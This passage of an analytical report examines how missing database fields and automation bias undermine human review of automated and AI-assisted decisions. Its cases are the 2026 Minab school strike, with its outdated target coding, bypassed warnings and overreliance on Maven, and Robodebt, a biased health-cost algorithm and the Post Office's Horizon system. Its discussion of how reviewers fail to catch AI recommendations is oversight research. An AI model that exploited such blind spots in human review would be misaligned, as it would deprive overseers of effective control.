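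The electricity reading is the best clue, because none of the three explanations accounts for it. A warehouse has no reason to light its upper floor only at weekends, residents would use power every day, and an ordinary school would use it on weekdays. But Heuer tells analysts to refine the grid by removing evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. An analyst who applies that rule mechanically will remove the electricity reading, because it counts equally against all three. No evidence then remains against "storage", so the analyst becomes more certain of an incomplete answer.

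A fourth column for "storage and part-time teaching" would make the reading the most useful item in the grid, because only the reading would distinguish the new explanation from plain storage. Heuer's procedure allows for adding a column. He has analysts reconsider their list of explanations in the same step in which they remove unhelpful evidence, and he recommends drawing up that list with colleagues who see the problem differently. It would also help to add a simple rule that any item contradicting every column is a reason to look for another column.

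### Tests of the method

Intelligence agencies taught the procedure for years before anyone tested it rigorously. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) studied 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Half had just learned the procedure and had to use it, while the other half could work however they liked. Each analyst received statistical clues about a person and estimated the probability that the person belonged to each of four tribes.

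The analysts who used the grid were better at judging which clues were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's. By contrast, a statistical correction reduced the average error by 61%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, examined the written work of 50 analysts on a similar problem. The analysts trained in the procedure didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. The two papers share two authors and use the same number of analysts and a similar task, so they shouldn't count as fully independent tests.

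*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the method did reduce confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. Heuer never promised correct answers, and he warned that the grid should not dictate the conclusion. He thought the method was useful partly because it leaves a record, from which a colleague can see which explanations and evidence the analyst considered. This helps an overseer, because a missing explanation is easier to spot in a written grid than in reasoning that was never written down.

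The tests by Mandel, Dhami and their colleagues also can't show whether the procedure helps people find an explanation missing from the list, because the four tribes were the only possibilities and the analysts knew all four from the start. The procedure could make people slightly worse at assigning probabilities to known options but better at thinking of new ones, or worse at both.

### When an AI system assembles the picture

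Heuer's analysts filled in their own grids, but Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that AI is changing this part of the work. In older military systems, commanders and their staff collect reports, compare them and build a picture of the situation by hand. With AI, machines do much more of the sorting and comparing, and generate possible explanations. People move from assembling the picture to interpreting it, judging the risks and deciding what to do.

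In Pfaff's opening example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles in an unusual formation. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then have the model search for signs of either, including radio signals and the movements of supply vehicles. This resembles Heuer's grid, with the software filling in most of the cells, and it has the same weakness. If the vehicles had spread out to avoid flooded ground, neither explanation would be right, and a search for radio signals and supply vehicles wouldn't reveal the flood.

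People who assemble a picture themselves also learn what went into it. The clerk who typed up the survey of 4 Canal Street saw the margin note about weekend classes, but the official who reads the finished row doesn't see it. Pfaff doesn't claim that the old way was better, and it also filtered out information, since the clerk left the note out of the register without using AI. According to the monograph, one army corps using AI could coordinate its artillery and air strikes with 20 people, while the same work had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War. With fewer people handling the reports, there are fewer chances for one of them to remember a school. Pfaff's argument is about design, though, and Pfaff doesn't measure how often that happens.

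Pfaff also doubts that a good track record is enough reason to trust such a system. Operators can check whether a model has correctly identified a tank, but they can't know in advance whether a plan will work, and a plan that fails may still have been the best available. Schema gaps make track records even less reliable. If the city scores its agent by comparing recommendations with the register, it will mark the recommendation for building 17 as fully correct.

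### Accepting what the machine recommends

People often accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. This is called automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, review decades of research and conclude that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions don't reliably prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish between following bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer of building 17 is at risk of both errors, since the agent recommends the demolition and gives no warning about the school.

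*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people notice events that a computer fails to flag. Participants monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with help from a computer that usually alerted them when something needed a response. When the computer missed an event, the people relying on it responded 59% of the time, while people working without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. Both groups had accurate gauges in plain view.

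Medical specialists show the effect too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

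Participants in both experiments had an easier task than the city's reviewer. The gauge showed the fault and the scan showed the tissue, so a more attentive person could have caught the error. Nothing on the demolition screen indicates the school, so the reviewer has to decide to look elsewhere. Automation bias probably makes reviewers less likely to do so, but neither experiment tested this.

One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of doing this with 199 participants, such as asking them to decide first or making them wait for the AI's answer. These methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's answer did, though people liked them less. The approach somewhat resembles the long list of car features, which made students consider their criteria before they rated the car. If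 the city's reviewers had to write down what would make a demolition dangerous before they opened the agent's recommendation, some would surely write "people inside" and then find that the register has no field for occupants.

### Room to disagree

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose a more elaborate remedy for a related job, in which AI agents label and link a company's data and a person approves the result. They worry that approval with a single click becomes a rubber stamp. In their design, agents put forward arguments for and against each possible label, with sources. The reviewer can accept, reject or change an argument, or add a new one, and the software recalculates the scores each time. (What an auditor can later learn from a record of such objections is a matter for the section on schema audits.)

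This lets a reviewer do much more than click an approve button. In the city, a reviewer could lower the score for "storage" by adding the argument "the upper floor is lit only at weekends". But in Akhtar and Freeman's steps, software lists the possible labels, the reviewer works on the arguments, and the label with the highest score is chosen. If the list contains only storage, dwelling and teaching, all of which are wrong for building 17, the reviewer can only keep the current label or switch to another wrong one. The reviewer would also need to be able to add a label or reply that none of them fits.

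Their plan for saving time has a similar weakness. A model first classifies each item and reports its confidence, and only the doubtful items go through the full argument. A person still reviews the others and their evidence. But a gap in the schema doesn't necessarily lower the model's confidence. Pallets, a haulage company as owner and a recent survey all point to "storage", so building 17 would probably skip the full argument.

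### The experiment that would join these findings

None of the researchers cited above changed the schema behind an AI system's recommendations and then measured what reviewers noticed. The fault-tree researchers varied the categories but used no machine advice. Skitka, Dratsch and their colleagues varied the machine's advice but kept the missing information visible. The claim that reviewers of an AI system will miss a schema gap is therefore an inference from separate findings, and most of the participants were students with nothing at stake.

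An omission and a recommendation together could have a worse effect than either alone, because an agent that never mentions occupants keeps the reviewer from thinking of them, and its recommendation gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. The effect could also be milder, because a professional reviewer may know the neighbourhood, be able to telephone the owner and fear the consequences of a mistake. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same buildings and recommendations, but show only one group a field for part-time use. If that field were blank for every building, both groups would have the same recorded facts, and any difference in how many reviewers telephoned the owner would come from the schema alone.

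## What part did database design play in the Minab school strike?

Database design appears to have contributed, but an outdated entry and a decision to bypass warnings probably mattered more. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The US military's target data still described the building as military, although it had been a school for about ten years. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so almost everything known about the database comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

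### The strike and the investigation

The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to AP's reconstruction (2026), staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to come and get their children. Explosions then hit at least five buildings in a compound that contained both the school and a Revolutionary Guard base.

Counts of the dead differ. AP reports that Airwars has identified 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iranian officials have said at least 175. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives the state media figure as at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. AP reports 168 as the state media's total, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. By Airwars' figures, at most 134 of the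 dead were children.

The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump had blamed Iran, and in late June he still said, "I don't think it was us."

An officer from outside Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the war, submitted findings to it in April, and CENTCOM held on to them. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) also reports that by early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further study. Members of Congress demanded the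 findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). No official findings appear to have come out by early December.

### How the building changed

The school building was once part of the naval base next door. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between them between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015. In 2022, more walls separated a medical clinic from the base, leaving the original military site divided into a base, a school and a clinic.

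People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA's "target coding" still labelled the school building as military, and that CENTCOM officers used outdated DIA data to create the coordinates for the strike. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had paid less attention to Iran's navy.

Old photographs alone can't explain the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, several years after the school got its own fence and entrances. Signs of a school were probably visible in the imagery, but someone confirming the position of a known base might not have looked for them.

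### What a target record contains

The DIA oversees the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). According to The Decoder, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff entering data by hand. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The DIA plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

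The full structure of an MIDB record isn't public. The Washington Post, The New York Times and Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a detailed account of a CNN report from July, mention or imply five kinds of information:

| Information | What officials have described | The entry for Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number | Not public |
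| Responsible agency | One agency must keep each entry up to date | Probably the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff |
| Function | The DIA supplies a "target coding" | Military, or "factory" according to one source |
| Location | CENTCOM works out coordinates from DIA data | The school building or its surroundings |
| Age | Software warns that information is old | More than ten years |

The second row shows that a field has little effect unless people act on it. Every entry in MIDB has an assigned agency, yet nobody updated this one, and a person familiar with the process could name only the two agencies most likely to have been responsible.

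Nobody has published the list of permitted functions, so it isn't clear whether "school" is one of them or whether an entry can have two functions. The military can record somewhere that a building is a school, because its no-strike lists exist for that purpose. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said that a target identified as a school would have been removed from the target list.

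Reports differ on whether the entry described the building or the whole compound. One of The Washington Post's sources said that the building was an approved target, identified as a factory, and The New York Times' sources also referred to the building. But Albergotti describes the compound as the target, and Harici says the outdated record was for the Guard facility next to the school. If the school building had its own entry, somebody only needed to correct one value. If one entry covered the compound and allowed only one function, it had the same defect as the city's "use" field, because "military" was true of the base but couldn't also describe the school and the clinic. On balance, the reports suggest a separate entry, though another of The Washington Post's sources mentioned an arms depot in the area and didn't know which building the military had meant to hit.

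### The analyst's note

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed. According to The Decoder, the analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. AP's source, an American official, said the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because a note recording only new walls and entrances would leave later readers to work out that the building was a school.

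The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. An officer who opened the target entry therefore couldn't follow a link to the note, just as the demolition reviewer couldn't get from building 17 to the education office's list of schools. But staff enter MIDB data by hand, so the analyst or someone who read the note could in principle have asked for a correction. US senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in July to ask what formal procedures analysts have for raising such concerns and what happens after they do.

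Staff looked at the building again after 2019. Kaine writes that they continued to revalidate it as a legitimate target, and The Decoder reports several reviews that led to no update. If each reviewer started from the same entry, their agreement added little evidence that the entry was right. The same problem affects military lawyers, who check targets at each level of command. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, notes that a lawyer relying on the DIA's classification would not have found the error.

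### Warnings about old data

CNN's report in July made the failure look less like one of database design. Its three sources said that the database used to develop targets contained automatic warnings about outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders approved strike lists anyway. Two of the sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. In Harici's account, a target could join a list only with a senior officer's approval, and both MIDB and MARS showed that the information needed an update before use. On these accounts, the database could represent the age of its information, and commanders knew about the problem.

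The warnings may still have been too general to be much use. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that the messages told senior officers that intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Analysts had thousands of entries to update before the war began, and they started with moving targets and immediate threats, leaving fixed sites such as the one in Minab for later. If a large share of the list had the same warning, a commander had no particular reason to worry about one building. Nobody has published how many entries had it.

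How specific the warnings were also affects who might face punishment. According to Just Security, a war crimes case against commanders is unlikely without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them of the misclassification. A military charge of dereliction of duty is more realistic, in its view, because it requires only a known duty and a culpable failure to perform it. A general warning about old data probably wouldn't support a war crimes case but could support a dereliction charge.

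Commanders could also have requested target vetting, a separate check on the intelligence behind a target that is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for these targets. In the last day or two before the strike, reviewers could also have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but Albergotti reports that it is unclear whether they did.

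### The dispute over AI

American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military planning software, to help choose targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. According to The Washington Post, Maven also suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude.

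It isn't known whether Maven or Claude helped select the school. CBS News could not verify whether the military used Claude in this strike. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site was probably already on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

The first accounts blamed people. In March, Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed 10 civilians in 2021.

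In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review also cited overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg report, lists this overreliance alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts, so its headline overstates its evidence. Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), a Persian-language summary, also cites Bloomberg on the outdated classification, but its figure of 268 dead children matches no other source.

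According to Erfan's summary, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it didn't do. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

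The March and September accounts are compatible, because one mostly explains how the wrong entry arose and the other why nobody caught it. People failed to correct the entry over many years. In February, staff who thought the software checked for old data had less reason to check for themselves, which is a form of automation bias. Just Security also raises the possibility that Maven took in the old DIA coding and made it look more carefully analyzed than it was.

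Bloomberg's report is harder to reconcile with CNN's, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data while other staff waited for Maven to give one. These may have been different people using different screens. Or the warnings may have stayed in the target database because Maven didn't import them. That would be a schema gap in the ontology layer, much like a builder dropping "last survey" from the properties that the city's agent can read. This is only a guess, because nobody has published a list of the fields that Maven receives from MIDB or MARS, but investigators could check it quickly.

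### Sorting the failures

Some of the reported failures had more to do with staffing than with data. A former head of harm assessments told AP that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection staff stopped work on updating the no-strike lists. According to Harici, CENTCOM's team of civilian casualty specialists shrank from ten people to one full-time employee. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary.

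| Reported failure | Most likely type | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| The target coding still marked the school as military | Data error | A single entry for the whole compound would make it a schema gap |
| The 2019 note had no link to the target entry | Schema gap | A working route for corrections would make the missing link less important |
| Later reviews left the entry unchanged | Data error | It was an override if a reviewer had read the note |
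| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Override | Warnings too general to act on would shift some blame to the design |
| Maven didn't flag the old data | Unclear | It was a schema gap if Maven had no field for the data's age |
| No-strike lists were out of date | Data error | – |
| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | None of the three | – |

The missing link to the analyst's note is the only failure in the table that is fairly clearly a schema gap. One tool held the observation and another held the target, and the combined system had no relation between them. The original error could have occurred without such a gap, and it resembles the outdated entry for building 18 in the demolition example.

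An outdated record can be enough to cause a disaster if the people using it assume someone has checked it. In 1999, according to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were spread too thin.

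### Would a different design have saved the school?

If the analyst's tool had automatically attached the 2019 note to the target entry, everyone who later opened the entry could have seen it. Unlike a general warning about old intelligence, the note was about this particular site, and if it had said explicitly that the building was a school, that would probably have been enough to remove the building from the list. But the link would not have changed the target coding, so software that selected targets by their coding would still have included the school. Staff might also not have had time for attached notes in the last days before the war, especially if this one mentioned only new walls. Nor would the link have helped with buildings that no analyst had noticed. The 2019 note could not have mentioned the separate walls of the clinic in the same compound, because they were built in 2022.

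A mandatory expiry date, after which an entry stops counting as valid unless somebody renews it, would have covered those buildings too. With a limit of one year, the school's entry would have expired about ten times between early 2016 and the strike. But staff reportedly kept revalidating the target, and each revalidation could have renewed the entry for another year. The rule would therefore have to require evidence, such as a recent image and a written statement of the building's current use. According to Harici, an image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard. Even with that requirement, an expiry date that produced only a message would have added little to the warnings that commanders bypassed. The rule would also have created more work for analysts who already had more entries than they could update.

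With an enforced stop, the software would have refused to add a target to a strike list until somebody had updated its entry. Palantir's software can similarly block an action when a user's request fails to meet set conditions. According to CNN's sources, a senior officer could approve a target despite the warnings. A stop would have removed that option or required approval from someone outside the chain of command. Because the Minab information was more than ten years old, the building would probably have stayed off the list on the first day. Of the three changes, this one depends least on anyone having noticed the school beforehand.

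The stop would not have corrected the entry. An analyst under pressure could have cleared it by confirming the old coding without looking at a new image, and commanders would surely have asked for an exemption in wartime. A stop would also have delayed attacks on some genuine military targets. The delay would do less harm for a fixed site than for a mobile missile launcher, although the people and equipment inside a naval base could leave once the war had begun.

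## What do civilian cases show?

Data design contributed to serious harm in three civilian cases, but its effect can be separated from the effects of law and management in only one. All three are better documented than the Minab strike. A royal commission investigated Australia's Robodebt scheme, the High Court in London examined the British Post Office's Horizon system, and researchers working with an American hospital obtained the inputs and outputs of a health-risk algorithm.

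| Case | What the system used | What the decision needed | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income over a year or other long period | Income in each fortnight | Conventional |
| Health-risk algorithm | Cost of a patient's care | How ill the patient was | Predictive model trained on past data |
| Horizon | Size of a cash shortfall | Also whether the branch disputed it | Conventional |

Of the three cases, only the health-risk algorithm counts as AI, and it was a statistical model that produced scores. None involved a language model or an AI agent.

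### Robodebt: annual income and fortnightly benefits

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used automated data matching to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings by fortnight. The tax office's data came from employers, who gave total earnings and a period of employment. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), employers didn't have to state that period more precisely than the financial year.

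The department's software compared the two sets of records and contacted people whose figures didn't match. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the department treated the excess benefit as a debt.

Suppose, using simplified rates, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Dana earns $1,300 a fortnight for the first ten fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income for the other sixteen fortnights, and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports $13,000 for the whole year, which averages $500 a fortnight.

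| Per fortnight | Ten fortnights in work | Sixteen fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $1,300 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged income | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $300 | $300 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | $200 |

The benefit due on averaged income is 500 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = $300, so the software calculates an overpayment of 16 × $200 = $3,200. A 10% penalty brings the demand to $3,520, though Dana owes nothing. On averaged income, she should also have received $300 in each of the ten fortnights she worked, or $3,000 in all. But the scheme looked for overpayments in fortnights when the department had paid a benefit, so this $3,000 would not reduce the demand.

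Someone who earned a steady $500 a fortnight but reported no income for sixteen fortnights would have the same tax record as Dana and really would owe $3,200. The tax record alone is therefore not enough to establish whether there is a debt.

Exact employment dates would have protected Dana, because dividing her $13,000 by ten gives her real income. They wouldn't have helped someone whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in an Austaxpolicy article that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

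The department's own database had a field for fortnightly income, and Dana had filled it in correctly. The tax data lacked this information, but the department chose to trust it over its own records.

### What people could see in Robodebt

The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. According to the Royal Commission, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017. Prime Minister Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, his statement on the report.

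Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted each recipient and, if a discrepancy remained, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Robodebt moved most of this work online and made recipients find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

Some recipients logged on and confirmed the employer's total because it was correct. The software then spread that total evenly over the period, which nobody had warned them it would do, and produced a false debt. The recipients had carefully checked the figure they were shown, much as the demolition reviewer might check the word "storage" for building 17.

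Staff did notice the problem. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an analysis from 2014, before the scheme began, in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. A difference could be small or in the recipient's favour, but the result should have stopped anyone from treating averages as proof. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process couldn't identify all the information needed to calculate a debt. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and wrote to the head of her department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

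Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had also warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The senior officials responsible can't blame the schema for hiding the problem from them, because others had pointed it out, so in this report's terms they overrode a warning about a schema gap.

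The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside overseer who investigates complaints about the government, reported on the scheme in April 2017 in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Glenn examined the software's rules and concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was correct as a description of the arithmetic. Glenn acknowledged that incomplete information could change the amount, and that averaging had overstated some debts and favoured other recipients. Even so, Glenn concentrated on clearer letters and better service, and the scheme continued until the government's top legal adviser found fault with averaging in September 2019.

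Glenn didn't have a fair chance to judge the scheme's legality. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts. That would help, but Glenn had already read the rules, so an expert would also need to ask whether the data could support them.

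### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) drew on records from 2013 to 2015 to study one widely used product. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one hospital. Patients whom the software scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra care, and doctors received a prompt to consider those above the 55th.

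The model's designers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. This made some sense because sicker patients usually cost more and insurers have exact records of costs. The designers also excluded race from the inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested for bias by comparing patients with the same score. For a score R and an outcome Y, an unbiased model should satisfy

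average Y among Black patients with score R = average Y among White patients with score R.

The answer depended on which outcome they used:

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who checked only costs would have found a reasonably fair model. The health measures showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care and had worse experiences when they got it. A model that predicted costs accurately therefore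 had to underestimate Black patients' needs.

Two sets of figures describe the effect of a correction. The first comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% of whom were Black. They replaced healthier White patients in this group with sicker Black patients from below the threshold until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model could know in advance.

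For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the outcome that each one predicted:

| Outcome predicted | Black share of highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The software's manufacturer then repeated the bias analysis on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a fix. When they replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, one measure of the bias fell by 84%.

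The doctors corrected very little of it. They saw information from patients' health records and insurance claims, and often knew the patients, but only 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band, the share would have been 26.9%. Factors that the data didn't capture, such as whether a patient wanted to join, could explain some of this shortfall. Still, this is one of the few real cases in which researchers could measure how much reviewers corrected for a badly chosen field, though the doctors had not been told to look for one.

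Unlike the city's register, the data could record the missing fact, and the model's inputs already included diagnosis codes. The mistake was using the cost field to stand for need, so an audit that only listed the available fields would have missed it.

### When nobody has recorded race

Obermeyer and colleagues could test for racial bias because the hospital had asked patients their race. Many organisations don't ask. Suppose a lender receives 50 applications from each of two ethnic groups and approves 60 in total. It might have approved 30 from each group, or 50 from one and 10 from the other. Without a field for ethnicity, the lender's records would be the same in either case, and an auditor couldn't tell which had happened.

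For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness. They found that practitioners often lack the demographic data they think they need to detect bias. Some had no access to personal data, while others worked in fields where the law required them to collect it. Auditors can sometimes estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses, but the estimates are wrong for many individuals, and people may reasonably object to a company guessing their race.

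There is a good case against simply adding the field. The people Andrus and colleagues interviewed raised problems of consent and of who defines the categories. A list of people's race, religion or health is also dangerous if it leaks or someone uses it for another purpose.

A tool used in American immigration enforcement shows that the second danger is real. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* (2026) reproduces a guide to software that Palantir made for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Officers can see potential deportation targets on a map and open a file on each person. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, says the files include fields for name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and an "address confidence score". According to Fortune (2026), the tool draws on data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An address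 that someone gave to see a doctor may therefore have helped ICE find them.

The address score estimates whether the person lives at an address, so even a perfect score wouldn't tell an officer who else lives there. The list of fields is not evidence that this gap has led to a wrongful arrest, and ELITE is mainly useful here as an example of data being put to a new use.

The European Union has tried to allow bias testing without permitting general collection of sensitive data. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a new Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, which allows developers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that artificial or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, protect the sensitive data, limit its re-use, and delete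 it once they have corrected the bias.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026). The rule previously covered only developers of high-risk systems, and now also covers organisations that use AI systems and developers of other kinds of AI. Europe's data protection authorities had wanted this extension limited to cases where the potential harm from bias was serious enough, according to an article on Mondaq.

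Article 4a only gives permission, so a company that never asked its customers their ethnicity must still collect or estimate it before testing. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until 2 December 2027. Companies are therefore under less pressure to test now. Once a company has deleted the data, a later auditor may be unable to repeat the test.

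### Horizon: a debt that the screen couldn't dispute

British post offices, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters, used an accounting system called Horizon. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to pay the shortfall.

Until 2005, subpostmasters could move a disputed sum into a local suspense account, a holding place for unexplained differences. The Post Office then removed this option as part of IMPACT, an overhaul of branch accounting. It had a reason, since a dishonest subpostmaster could use a suspense account to hide a theft. But afterwards the main choices on the screen were to pay the money or "settle centrally", which moved the shortfall to the Post Office's central accounts as a debt. Horizon had no option for recording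 a dispute. A subpostmaster who disagreed had to telephone a helpline, and still had to complete the accounts before moving the branch into the next trading period.

Suppose the count is £1,000 short. An assistant may have stolen the money, someone may have miscounted, or a software fault may have recorded a payment that never took place. The subpostmaster settles centrally in each case, and the entries look alike. Someone in head office who reads only the accounts will see that the subpostmaster accepted a debt, even if the subpostmaster disputed it by telephone.

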